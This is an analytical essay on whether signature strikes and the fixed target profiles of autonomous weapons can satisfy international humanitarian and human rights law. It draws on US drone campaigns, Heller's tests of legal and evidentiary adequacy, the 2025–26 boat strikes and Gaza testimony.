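# Signature strikes and autonomous weapons: can fixed targeting criteria satisfy the laws of war?

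## Background: signature strikes and the legal rules on choosing targets

A signature strike is an attack on people whose identities the attacker does not know, but whose behaviour, location or travelling companions match a pattern that the attacker associates with fighters. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* explains that "signature" refers to intelligence signs that suggest militant activity. A personality strike is an attack on an identified individual. In a lecture reported by UCLA, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gave the example of the 2011 strike in Yemen that killed the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki. Both terms come from the US drone campaigns that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

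In a personality strike, the attacker can have the wrong man or bad information about the right one, but someone can at least check the file on a particular person. In a signature strike there is no such file, so the attacker has only the pattern of behavior as grounds for treating the person as a lawful target.

### The US campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

The first US drone strike outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan took place in Yemen on 3 November 2002, according to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023). It killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda operative. In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko writes that an analyst recognised al-Harithi's voice on a satellite call from a moving car, and a CIA drone then destroyed the car. The missile also killed four unknown Yemenis and a US citizen, Ahmed Hijazi, whose presence the CIA had not known about.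 Zenko counts this as a signature strike, which seems doubtful because the CIA fired after identifying al-Harithi. One official also later defended Hijazi's death as collateral damage, not on the grounds that he matched a pattern.

Signature strikes in the usual sense began in early 2008, when the Bush administration allowed operators in Pakistan to hit convoys that looked like those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders. The operators did not have to confirm who was inside if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. That summer the administration loosened the test again, to what one official called "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard". By Zenko's account, President Obama objected when a CIA official first told him that the agency did not necessarily know who the men on the ground were. But he let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorised them in Yemen. Regular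 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia had begun in 2011. The CIA meanwhile renamed signature strikes "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

Strike counts for the campaigns vary. Defense Priorities, a US think tank, counts 61 strikes under Bush in the three countries, 48 of them in Pakistan. AOAV's *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes* puts the Bush total at around 50 and the Obama total at over 500. The share that were signature strikes is even less certain. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, says the vast majority were; ProPublica says only that attacks on unknown militants reportedly may account for most. Officials mostly spoke about the practice anonymously, so nobody outside government could determine the share.

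US drones killed at least 2,300 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2014, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures cited by Heyns, Akande and colleagues in *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*. The Bureau had identified 420 of the dead as civilians. That figure covers only people whom somebody managed to identify, so the rest cannot all be counted as fighters.

Accounts of these strikes repeatedly use the phrase "military-age male", meaning a man or boy who looks old enough to fight. The phrase describes appearance and is not a legal category, and Zenko points out that US military doctrine does not define it either.

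### Proxies and legal facts

Kristina Benson, a researcher quoted by AOAV, describes a signature as a "proxy" for the things that make a person targetable in law. A proxy is an observable feature, such as sex, age, route, phone use or the shape of a vehicle, used in place of the legal fact that makes a person or object a lawful target. A drone camera can show six men loading a truck but not what role, if any, each of them has in an armed group, and that role may decide whether an attack on them is lawful.

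Some proxies correspond closely to the fact that matters legally. Soldiers have long relied on uniforms, for example, as a proxy for membership of an armed force. Using a proxy therefore does not in itself make a strike unlawful. Heyns and colleagues make this point about signatures, arguing that what matters is whether the chosen characteristics bear on the legal test.

How often a proxy is wrong depends partly on the base rate and the false-alarm rate. The base rate is the share of the observed population who are lawful targets. The false-alarm rate is the share of civilians whom a rule or software wrongly marks as targets. In a valley where almost everyone is a civilian, a rule or software with a low false-alarm rate can still mark many civilians as targets.

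### Who may be attacked

Most of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It mainly covers wars between states, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. However, many of its targeting rules bind all parties as customary law, including in conflicts between a state and an armed group, the setting for most drone strikes.

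Under the basic rule of distinction, parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

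The treaty defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a population that spontaneously takes up arms against an invader. This definition works tolerably well when armies wear uniforms, but badly against a group with no uniforms or membership rolls, and the treaties on such conflicts do not define "civilian" at all. The most influential attempt to fill this gap is *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published after five years of expert meetings. It sets out the ICRC's own reading of the law and is not legally binding. Under that reading, a person on the non-state side can become a lawful target in two ways.

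One is direct participation in hostilities, meaning conduct by which a civilian loses protection from attack for as long as it lasts. Melzer's test has three requirements, and an act must meet all of them:

- The act is likely to harm the military operations or capacity of a party, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects (threshold of harm).
- The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part (direct causation).
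- The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another (belligerent nexus).

A villager who buries a bomb under a road that an army convoy is about to use would meet the test. He loses his protection from attack while he prepares for that specific act, walks to the road, buries the bomb and walks back. He regains that protection once he is home, though the police may still arrest him. Someone who makes or transports weapons unconnected to any specific operation does not meet the test, because the causal link to harm is too indirect.

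The other way to become targetable is to have a continuous combat function, a lasting fighting role in an organised armed group. Such a person can be targeted at any time, even when asleep, until he gives up the role. Melzer rules out basing membership on family ties or "abstract affiliation". Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in the fighting.

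Critics object that this favours insurgents, because an army cook is a lawful target and an insurgent cook is not. Some therefore propose to treat anyone who does a job that soldiers do in a regular army as a member of the group. Heyns and colleagues find the symmetry superficially attractive but note that regular armies employ people in a very wide range of jobs, and that an attacker would still need some criterion for telling who belongs to a group without formal membership. The dispute affects what evidence a signature strike needs. Evidence that a man works for the group might be enough on the wider view, but the ICRC's view requires evidence that he fights for it, which is much harder to see from the air.

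### Doubt, precautions and proportionality

Article 50 requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Melzer applies the same presumption to doubt about whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities and whether someone has joined an armed group. He adds that the standard cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial and depends on the certainty that the attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. How much doubt this standard allows is contested.

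Article 57 then lists the precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful (target verification), choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack once they can see that the target is not a lawful one. Feasible means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The duty to cancel poses a problem for any rule written beforehand, because it depends on facts that may emerge only after the attack has begun.

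Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It does not permit an attacker to aim at civilians, whatever the advantage. Applying it correctly also depends on getting distinction right. If a bad proxy leads an attacker to class four farmers as fighters, the attacker will not count their expected deaths as civilian harm and may count them as military advantage instead.

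### Armed conflict and human rights law

All of these rules belong to international humanitarian law, which applies only where an armed conflict exists. Heyns and colleagues explain that violence between a state and an armed group counts as an armed conflict if the group is sufficiently organised and the fighting is sufficiently intense. This is a question of fact, and a government cannot settle it by declaring itself at war. Drone strikes by themselves are unlikely to reach the required intensity. According to Opinio Juris' *The Human Rights Committee’s General Comment No. 36* (2019), even in a country at war, humanitarian law covers only force with a clear link to the conflict.

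Outside armed conflict, human rights law alone governs killing by the state. It allows intentional lethal force only against an imminent threat to life, and only when less harmful means, such as arrest, would not suffice. States may not derogate from the right to life even in wartime, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*. The International Court of Justice has reconciled the two bodies of law by holding that, in armed conflict, humanitarian law determines which killings count as arbitrary.

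The law restricts targeted killing much more tightly outside armed conflict than within it. In a 2013 report to the General Assembly, a United Nations special rapporteur wrote that drawing up a list of individual military targets in an armed conflict, on reliable intelligence, is a model application of the principle of distinction. The rapporteur added that outside armed conflict, human rights law prohibits almost any counter-terrorism operation whose sole or main purpose is to kill. Philip Alston, another UN rapporteur, had reached a similar conclusion in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). The Nuhanovic Foundation summarises his view as that targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict is "almost never likely to be legal".

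In an armed conflict, a signature that identified members of an armed group without error would satisfy distinction if all the members it identified had a continuous combat function. Outside an armed conflict, the same signature would not justify a strike. The attacker would have to show that these people were about to kill someone and that nothing else could stop them, and membership in the group does not establish either.

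There is often dispute over which legal regime covered a given strike in Pakistan, Yemen or Somalia. On one view, the fight against al-Qaeda is a single armed conflict that follows its members across borders. The ICRC rejects this and classifies each situation separately. Heyns and colleagues consider such a conflict conceivable, but only if the people under attack all belong to the same organised group. A strike on another state's territory must also comply with the UN Charter, which governs whether a state may use force there at all.

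### Weapons that apply a pattern themselves

In a signature strike, people watch the screen and decide whether the pattern is present. An autonomous weapon takes over that step. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and people then decide whether to attack. The ICRC stresses that humanitarian law applies to the use of both.

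Every autonomous weapon needs a target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which it applies force. Richard Moyes developed the idea in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for the British organisation Article 36. Moyes writes that a commander using an ordinary gun or bomb applies force to a "where and when", while a commander using a sensor-driven weapon applies it to a "what" and does not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

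Moyes also separates the profile from the things its users want to hit. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms. Its users mean it for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can weigh enough to set it off. The profile, in this case weight, is in effect a proxy for an enemy soldier, and the mine can't detect anything else.

How serious that gap is depends on the target. Some weapons home in on the radio emission of a particular type of air-defence radar. Hardly anything else emits that signal, and a working air-defence radar usually makes an effective contribution to military action, so the profile is a good guide to whether a target meets the first part of the Article 52 test. It is less reliable for the second part, military advantage. If the attacker's own troops have captured the radar and left it running, the signal is the same, but destroying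 the radar no longer offers a military advantage. The signal also doesn't show who is sheltering next to the radar.

A profile for a human figure carrying a long object fits a man with a rifle, but also a shepherd with a staff or a boy with a length of pipe. Better sensors might pick out the rifles, but civilians in many places commonly carry guns, and Heyns and colleagues conclude that being armed is not enough to displace the presumption of civilian status. Detecting rifles also would not exclude a fighter who is trying to surrender with the rifle still in his hand, whom Article 41 of the Protocol protects. The sensor measures something close to the legally relevant fact in the radar case, but here it measures only an outline, when the relevant fact is a person's role or course of conduct.

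If a decision-support system uses the same profile, someone can at least check for what the profile leaves out before anyone fires, though the ICRC warns that people may rely too heavily on the system's suggestions. The 2008 convoy rule was an earlier version of this arrangement, in which officials set the pattern beforehand and operators looked for matches. In each of these cases, someone fixes the criteria before the particular target appears. The question is which part of the legal judgment they have made by then, and which part someone still has to make.

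## The signatures used, and which can lawfully mark a person as a target

The US government has not published the signatures it uses. Lawyers and journalists have pieced them together from leaks, officials' speeches and the strikes themselves, so any account of the method draws on a few documents and a lot of information from reporters' unnamed sources.

### From video feed to approval

In a 2012 post on his blog *Geographical Imaginations*, the geographer Derek Gregory writes that signature strikes often follow long surveillance rather than a sudden threat. Drones film an area continuously, agencies collect phone data, and analysts use software to pick out individuals' movements and contacts. This produces a "pattern of life", a record of where people go, when, and whom they deal with.

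One tool is link analysis, which maps people or phones as points and the calls or visits between them as lines. The journalist Gareth Porter, writing about the military's kill-or-capture list in Afghanistan, objected that this method only counts contacts. It cannot distinguish a commander's accomplice from his cousin, so a civilian who often calls numbers on the list may end up on it himself.

Analysts then check whether a person or group fits criteria in military targeting directives, according to Ben Emmerson, a UN special rapporteur quoted at length in the New York City Bar Association's *The Legality Under International Law of Targeted Killings by Drones* (2014). The directives are secret, but press reports mention signatures such as men travelling in convoy or carrying weapons, people loading a truck with what looks like bomb-making material, and people crossing a border several times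 in a short period. People in the State Department reportedly joked that the CIA would mistake a few men exercising for a terrorist training camp.

President Obama made the final decision on personality strikes himself, but signature strikes did not need his personal approval, according to *Investigating the Relationship Between Targeted Killing, American Exceptionalism, and Kriegsraison* (Connolly, 2019). That left the decision to lower-ranking officials.

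Documents describe parts of this process, mostly in Afghanistan. In a 2008 study for the US Army, Colonel James Garrett described how a joint targeting group, with members from the CIA and special forces, ordered air strikes on senior Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders, but those strikes targeted named people. The best record of the pattern-matching step is the redacted military inquiry into a February 2010 attack on three vehicles carrying civilians in Uruzgan province. A drone crew in Nevada watched the vehicles for about three hours, with a radio link to a controller near the scene and an online link to image analysts in Florida. The crew took cylindrical objects for rifles, called adolescents "military-aged males" and treated praying as a sign of the Taliban.

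Officials have said very little publicly about the signatures behind the CIA's strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. The account of the 2008 loosening of the rules comes from anonymous officials, one of whom spoke of "a Chinese menu" of strike options. Anonymous officials also claimed in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes, but nobody outside the government could check this. On the record, officials have mainly offered general assurances that US strikes comply with the law. The United States does specifically deny that being a military-age male near an armed group is enough to make someone a target.

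### Heller's two tests

Scholars had paid almost no attention to whether signature strikes were legal when Kevin Jon Heller wrote his 2013 article, as he noted in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012). He began by explaining that a state may have a right of self-defence that lets it use force in Pakistan, but it still needs a legal ground for killing a particular person there. He thought US officials conflated the two questions.

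Assuming that humanitarian law applies, Heller asks two things about each strike:

- **Legal adequacy:** if the signature is true of a person, is that enough to make him targetable?
- **Evidentiary adequacy:** did the attacker have enough evidence that this person was displaying the signature?

A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes. Heller counted at least fourteen signatures and sorted them by legal adequacy, using a method Connolly describes.

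| Signature | Legally adequate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Yes | Planning an attack is direct participation in hostilities |
| Transporting weapons | Yes | The weapons and the vehicle are military objectives |
| Handling explosives | Yes | The explosives are military objectives, and so is the place where people make or store them |
| Al-Qaeda compound | Yes | A compound in military use is a military objective |
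| Al-Qaeda training camp | Yes | The camp is a military objective |
| Military-age males in an area of known terrorist activity | No | Sex, age and location do not show a fighting role |
| Consorting with known militants | No | Sympathising or collaborating with a group does not make a person targetable |
| Armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | No | Carrying a weapon does not make a person targetable |
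| "Suspicious" compound in an area al-Qaeda controls | No | Suspicion and location do not establish military use |
| Armed men travelling towards fighting | Possibly | Adequate if they are going there for a specific hostile purpose |
| Operating an al-Qaeda training camp; training to join al-Qaeda (two signatures) | Possibly | A trainee outside a camp is targetable if he is preparing for a specific operation or has already fought, but not if he is only a reservist |
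| Facilitating terrorist activity | Possibly | Guiding fighters counts as direct participation; financing them does not |
| Rest areas | Possibly | A barracks qualifies; a family house that sometimes lodges fighters does not |

Accounts of Heller's view differ on why the inadequate signatures fail. According to UCLA's report of his 2013 lecture, they fail for lack of evidence. Connolly, who quotes Heller's article directly, reports that he calls them "plainly inconsistent with the principle of distinction", which is a legal defect rather than an evidentiary one. Connolly's account fits the examples better. The difference matters because an attacker can remedy a lack of evidence with a better camera or longer surveillance, but neither helps if what they confirm is legally irrelevant.

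Heller also worried about evidence. International law sets no agreed level of certainty for attacking someone whose name is unknown, and the government kept its evidence secret. Drones had trouble telling people apart in crowded towns and under vegetation. He argued that analysts could confirm someone belonged to an armed group only by tracking that person over time and drawing on intercepts and human sources. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who seldom received that much attention, and he thought such sources were unlikely to exist in the parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the strikes took place.

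Heller cited a Reuters report that only 8% of some 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior enough for the CIA to have known who they were. If that is right, the CIA probably had the weakest evidence against the kind of people the drones killed most often.

### Explosives, company and a column of armed men

Suppose a drone films three men carrying drums from a truck into a shed, and a reliable informant has said that the drums hold home-made explosive. Heller would call a strike "clearly" legal because the explosive and the shed are both military objectives. His reasoning depends on the drums and barely addresses the men. He writes that the deaths of people who transport weapons would be "permissible collateral damage", a phrase that makes sense only if those people are not themselves the target.

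Connolly objects that Heller overlooks Melzer's rule, under which making or moving weapons counts as direct participation in hostilities only when it is part of a specific operation. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed that munitions factory workers are civilians who take no direct part in hostilities. They disagreed about bomb-makers, and some thought a bomb-maker could have a continuous combat function if he gave his group a capability it would otherwise lack.

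If the three men are labourers hired for the afternoon, they are still civilians, and the attacker has to weigh their expected deaths against the value of destroying the drums. The strike may well be proportionate. But if the men finish unloading and walk home, the attacker has no ground for following them and firing, because the signature justified an attack only on the explosives. Without the informant, the evidence might also be too weak to justify the strike, since drums of diesel look much the same from above as drums of explosives.

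Evidence that a person consorts with known militants can be excellent and still not show that he is a lawful target. Suppose analysts watch a man visit a known commander every week for two months and record daily calls between them. He clearly consorts with the commander, but he could be a deputy, a brother, a creditor or a village elder trying to keep the fighting away. Heller argues that even the less innocent explanations, sympathy and collaboration, do not make a person a lawful target. The visits may be a good reason to keep watching him. If he later helps to lay an ambush, that act makes him targetable, regardless of the visits.

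Link analysis is a more technical version of this signature, but it still measures only contact, even when it records forty calls to a commander. The same objection applies to targeting people who lodge fighters. Emmerson considered that there was evidence of US attacks on people who had harboured identified targets, and Heller lists lodging among the "war-sustaining" activities that do not make a civilian lose protection from attack.

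Whether armed men travelling towards fighting can lawfully be targeted depends on facts that the signature doesn't include. For example, ten men with rifles might set off in two pickups towards a district where government troops are under attack. If the force considering a strike has evidence that the men mean to join that attack, Heller says, it does not have to wait until they arrive or open fire. But nearly all men in Yemen carry guns, and the same road leads to nearby villages, where the men could be going to guard their families' houses or bring relatives out.

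If the destination is unknown, the signature is just armed men in trucks in al-Qaeda territory, which Heller rejects outright. Even a known destination is not enough, because whether the men can be targeted depends on why they are going there, and video shows only their direction. An intercepted call or an informant might reveal their purpose, but Heller thought the United States was unlikely to have such sources in the places where it used signature strikes most.

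Some of the other conditional signatures are too broad to apply as they stand. "Facilitating terrorist activity" includes scouting in enemy territory, guiding fighters and bringing them ammunition during a battle, which Heller accepts as direct participation, but also recruitment, propaganda and cooking, which he does not. An operator cannot know from the word "facilitator" alone which of these a person is doing.

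Lawyers disagree about trainees even when they agree on the facts. Under Melzer's guidance, someone recruited, trained and equipped by a group to fight continuously may have a combat function even before committing a hostile act. Elvina Pothelet, writing about French strikes on Islamic State camps, doubted that recruits training for suicide attacks in Europe met that test, since they would never have a continuous role. Charles Dunlap replied that in practice states do not distinguish between trainees in a camp by what they will do later.

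### The case for the US approach

This sorting assumes something close to the ICRC's reading of who may be attacked, which the United States does not accept. According to the New York City Bar Association, the US government considers any "fighter" in a conflict with an armed group a lawful target but has not explained the specific criteria it uses. A Justice Department white paper bases this position on the ordinary right of a party at war to attack members of the enemy's forces.

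Emmerson reported that some US military lawyers go further, holding that every member of an armed group except medical and religious personnel can be targeted at all times, whatever their job. They argue partly that insurgents hide their roles, so it is unrealistic to demand solid intelligence on what each member does. They also complain that the ICRC's approach would protect people who assemble and store roadside bombs.

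If the membership view is right, several of Heller's conditional signatures become much easier to satisfy. Under it, a member who runs a guesthouse for fighters can be targeted, and so can a recruit who has never fired a shot. It makes much less difference to the signatures he rejects, because meeting a militant does not make someone a member, and neither does driving an armed truck through territory where most armed men belong to no group. The attacker would have less to prove about a man's role in the group but would still have to prove that he joined it. The Bar Association itself, however, applies the ICRC's tests.

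The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* also widens the class of targetable civilians by counting the benefit that a civilian's act brings to one side, whereas the ICRC considers only the harm it does to the other. On this basis, the lawyer Butch Bracknell argued that US forces could target the drivers of oil trucks that raised money for Islamic State, even though the group had forced or pressured many of them into the work. According to Connolly, whether Bracknell is right depends on whether the manual's view or Melzer's is correct. Haque, another legal scholar, replied that a civilian's contribution to a war effort does not become participation in hostilities just because it is valuable.

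A better argument for signature strikes rests on conduct rather than membership. Pejic, whom Connolly quotes, points out that distinction has never required an attacker to know a target's name, and that in most fighting nobody could. An attacker does need evidence of a combat function or of direct participation, but conduct can supply it. Under Melzer's guidance, "conclusive behavior", such as repeatedly taking part in hostilities in support of a group, can identify a continuous combat function.

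Conduct can even be safer evidence than a name. If a drone crew sees the same man fire mortars at a base on three nights, that is better proof of his role than his name on a list compiled from phone records. Strikes on named targets can also kill the wrong person. A 2010 strike in Takhar province, Afghanistan, was meant for a Taliban official but killed a parliamentary candidate's election agent. By contrast, *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a study by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg for the research organisation RAND, describes the June 2015 strike in Yemen that killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. The attackers had relied on patterns of suspected militant activity and did not know beforehand whom they would hit.

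That strike is evidence that patterns can find fighters, but it doesn't show how many civilians the same patterns pick out. The argument from conduct also works only when the conduct is hostile, such as firing a mortar. Most of the leaked signatures describe what people do with fighters or in places where fighters live. The military lawyer Gary Solis concludes that a strike on an unnamed person can satisfy distinction only if intercepts or human intelligence confirm his status and there are checks on the ground afterwards. That seems too strict for the man firing the mortar, but it is about right for the man who visits the commander.

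### Whether the adequate signatures are proxies at all

Several of the signatures Heller considers adequate describe the legal fact itself, or most of it, rather than a proxy for it. Planning an attack, for example, is itself direct participation in hostilities. "Al-Qaeda compound" already includes the conclusion that al-Qaeda uses the building, which is most of what a lawyer would need to know.

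But a drone crew can't see these things directly. It sees four men talking in a courtyard, or a high wall with a guard at the gate. The proxies therefore return as evidence when an analyst decides that the talk is planning or that the walled house belongs to al-Qaeda. Even if the analyst is right about the building, that doesn't establish who is inside. Before a strike in Pakistan in January 2015, intelligence analysts had "high confidence" that al-Qaeda was using a compound, and the attack killed two Western hostages along with four suspected militants.

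Of the signatures a camera can detect, transporting weapons and handling explosives come closest to lawfully marking a person as a target. As with the air-defence radar, the sensor detects the military objective itself, but identifying that object does not establish the status of the people beside it.

The four signatures that Heller rejects all rely on things that are visible from the air or easy to look up: people's age and sex, the company they keep, weapons, or a walled house in a suspect district. With the partial exception of weapons and explosives, a sensor can match only the signatures he rejects, because the lawful ones require a person to work out what other people are doing and why.

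An agency could therefore comply with the law on paper but not in practice. It could adopt only the five signatures Heller considers adequate, while its operators still treated a suspicious-looking compound as an al-Qaeda compound, which Heller rejects. Someone reading the directive could not detect this without seeing the evidence behind individual strikes, which the United States keeps secret.

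### US strikes on alleged drug boats since September 2025

Since 2025 the US military has also attacked people at sea without necessarily knowing who they are. On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an order allowing lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring the military to positively identify anyone aboard. The dates come from *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the legal memo behind the strikes. The first attack was in the Caribbean on 2 September, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued the memo three days later. The campaign has since spread to the eastern Pacific.

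Trump wrote that the eleven people killed in the first strike were "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Members of Congress doubted this from the start, according to The Intercept (2026), and wondered why so many people were on one boat. At a classified briefing, officials presented intercepted conversations between the people aboard. A source told the broadcaster KION that these suggested the boat was carrying traffickers and drugs. So the military had more than the boat's shape and course to go on, but by this account its evidence was of smuggling.

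In later briefings, officials claimed less about the identities of the people aboard the boats. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters after an October 2025 briefing that officials "do not need to positively identify individuals" aboard. They had only to "prove a connection" to a listed gang, as The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* reports. By then the Pentagon had acknowledged 14 strikes and 61 deaths. Seven government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the military had admitted in classified briefings to not knowing exactly whom it was killing.

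The administration's legal argument resembles the membership view. Officials have said that the people on the first boat were legitimate military targets because they belonged to a designated terrorist organisation and were heading for the United States. But a US designation does not create an armed conflict. Even if there were one, membership would have to mean membership of an armed force, and many people work for a drug gang without fighting for it. The "connection" Jacobs described is looser than membership and, on its face, closer to consorting with known militants than to joining them.

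Carrying drugs also fails Heller's legal test, because cocaine is not a weapon and smuggling it is not an act of hostilities. The closest analogy is Islamic State's oil trucks, whose cargo raised money for an armed group that was clearly at war, and even there the ICRC's approach protects the drivers. On this reading, a boat's crew could not lawfully be targeted even if it were certain that the boat was carrying cocaine.

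Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, published a letter showing that 21% of Coast Guard interdictions turn up no drugs, which gives a rough indication of how often the evidence is wrong. Michigan Public (2025) took this to suggest that at least one in five strikes could be in error. The figure is too weak to support that estimate, because the military may choose boats on better or worse intelligence than the Coast Guard does, and crews sometimes throw their cargo overboard. It also measures only whether drugs were found, not whether anyone aboard was a lawful target. The Coast Guard can calculate an error rate because it boards and searches the boats, whereas much of the evidence sinks after a missile strike.

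Most of the published objections concern whether there is a war at all, a question that comes before which signatures are lawful. Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that the boat strikes would be illegal even if Congress authorised them, because the United States is not in an armed conflict with the cartels. Harrison (2026), in *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder*, calls them summary executions and argues that Congress is missing this by debating war powers and war crimes. Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara (2026) argue in *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* that the strikes unlawfully extend military force into a law enforcement mission.

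If these critics are right, the stricter rules of human rights law apply, and the signatures hardly matter. The US Coast Guard stops and searches such boats, so the government would struggle to argue that killing the crews was the only way to stop a threat to life. Heller concluded in 2013 that most signature strikes that humanitarian law permits would violate human rights law, even though those strikes targeted suspected fighters.

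Firing the second missile in the first strike looks unlawful whichever body of law applies. Admiral Bradley ordered it about 45 minutes after the first missile threw survivors into the water, and it killed them. A US official told The Intercept that Bradley had not taken their waving for a "two-arm surrender". But the law of armed conflict protects people put out of action by wounds or shipwreck, whether or not they surrender.

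On 30 November 2026 the US military killed six people on a boat in the Caribbean, in what Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts as the 73rd disclosed attack. US Southern Command, which directs the campaign, gave no names, nationalities or exact location. It said that the target was a "go-fast vessel" on "established narco-trafficking routes" and that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was trafficking drugs. The command used the same phrases about a strike that killed two people on 5 December. That strike brought the death toll since September 2025 to at least 248, according to an Associated Press count in Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). The type of boat and the route are proxies that fishermen, ferrymen and migrants could all match. Any other grounds for the strikes depend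 on intelligence that the command has not released.

Critics have turned to Congress and the courts. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, proposes using the annual defence bill to end the strikes. In the lawsuit over the memo, Judge Engelmayer held on 30 September that presidential privilege may protect the whole document, but he ordered the government to show him how widely it had circulated. He also found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes" (quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale*, 2026). The government asked him to withdraw the order, and on 27 October he refused, calling its arguments "baseless". *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that the two sides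 were still fighting over the memo in late November. Some members of Congress have read the memo and criticised its reasoning, but the public has not seen it.

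## "Military-age male" as a reason to strike and as a way of counting the dead

One of the signatures Heller rejects is being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity. Officials can also use that description to forecast how many civilians a strike will kill and to classify the dead afterwards. Accounts of the drone campaigns often don't distinguish between these uses.

Suppose a drone crew is watching a house with five men, two women and three children inside. An officer might order an attack simply because the men look old enough to fight. Or an intercepted call might show that one of the men is a wanted commander. An analyst then has to forecast how many civilians a strike would kill. If the analyst leaves out the other four men because of their age and sex, the forecast is five deaths when there could be nine. After the strike, whoever records the deaths may count the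 four men as enemies killed without knowing who they were.

Attacking men for their age and sex would violate the principle of distinction. Leaving civilian men out of the forecast of civilian deaths distorts the proportionality assessment. Recording them as combatants after they are killed hides the evidence needed to judge the targeting and the forecasts.

### Choosing whom to strike

Being a man of about 25 is neither an act, which direct participation in hostilities requires, nor a role in an armed group. Even under the broader US view of membership, the attacker has to show that the man belongs to the group. Attackers also guess "military age" from appearance, and a tall boy of fourteen may look like a man on a drone feed. The description is some evidence that a person is a fighter, since most fighters are men, but in most places it also fits many men who do not fight, and they are the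 majority.

The Pentagon accepted the core of this objection when it revised its *Law of War Manual* in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, quotes the new text of section 5.4.3.2. Under that text, commanders may treat age and gender as relevant, but without additional information it would be "speculative and insufficient" to class someone as a target because he is a man of military age.

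That rules out relying on the category alone, but it is less clear what the additional information has to show. A man's presence in a district that al-Qaeda controls is additional information, and so is the fact that he was standing next to a commander. Heller rejects signatures built on either fact because neither shows a fighting role. Elsewhere in the section, the Pentagon defines relevant information as whatever bears on the legal test for a target. A careful reader should therefore reach Heller's answer, but someone reading in a hurry could treat any second fact as enough.

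The passage covers only decisions to attack, so it gives no guidance on predicting civilian deaths or classifying the dead. It is also written for Pentagon personnel, whereas the CIA carried out the strikes in Pakistan.

There is little public evidence that US forces ever chose targets by age and sex alone. The signature Heller describes closely matches the wording of a 2012 explanation by officials, who referred to people "in an area of known terrorist activity", but those officials were defending how they counted the dead. If the signature comes from that explanation, it is weak evidence that anyone was targeted for matching it. The Uruzgan drone crew did call adolescents "military-aged males" before an attack, but they also cited other supposed signs, such as rifles and praying.

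Much more direct evidence comes from Gaza. In April 2025 Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans that collects soldiers' testimony, published accounts of a buffer zone the army had cleared along the inside of Gaza's border. The zone was 800 to 1,500 metres deep by December 2024, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Israeli soldiers describe clearance of 'kill zone' on Gaza's edge*, and the army has since expanded it. A sergeant first class who served in northern Gaza in August 2024 said his orders for the zone were "Adult, male — kill." The orders for women and children were to shoot to drive them away. A tank crew would aim slightly away from the person, he said, and fire a machine-gun volley at a concrete wall so that people heard it and ran.

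Nothing on the ground marked the edge of the zone. The sergeant said that reservists kept asking whether Palestinians knew the zone existed, and that nobody really had an answer. According to him, the reasoning behind the order was that only someone who wanted to die, or was prepared to risk it, would enter an area he knew to be a kill zone. That reasoning works only if the man knows where the zone begins, and by the sergeant's account the army had not told him. The army had also flattened farmland to make the zone, so a man might have walked into it to look at his own field.

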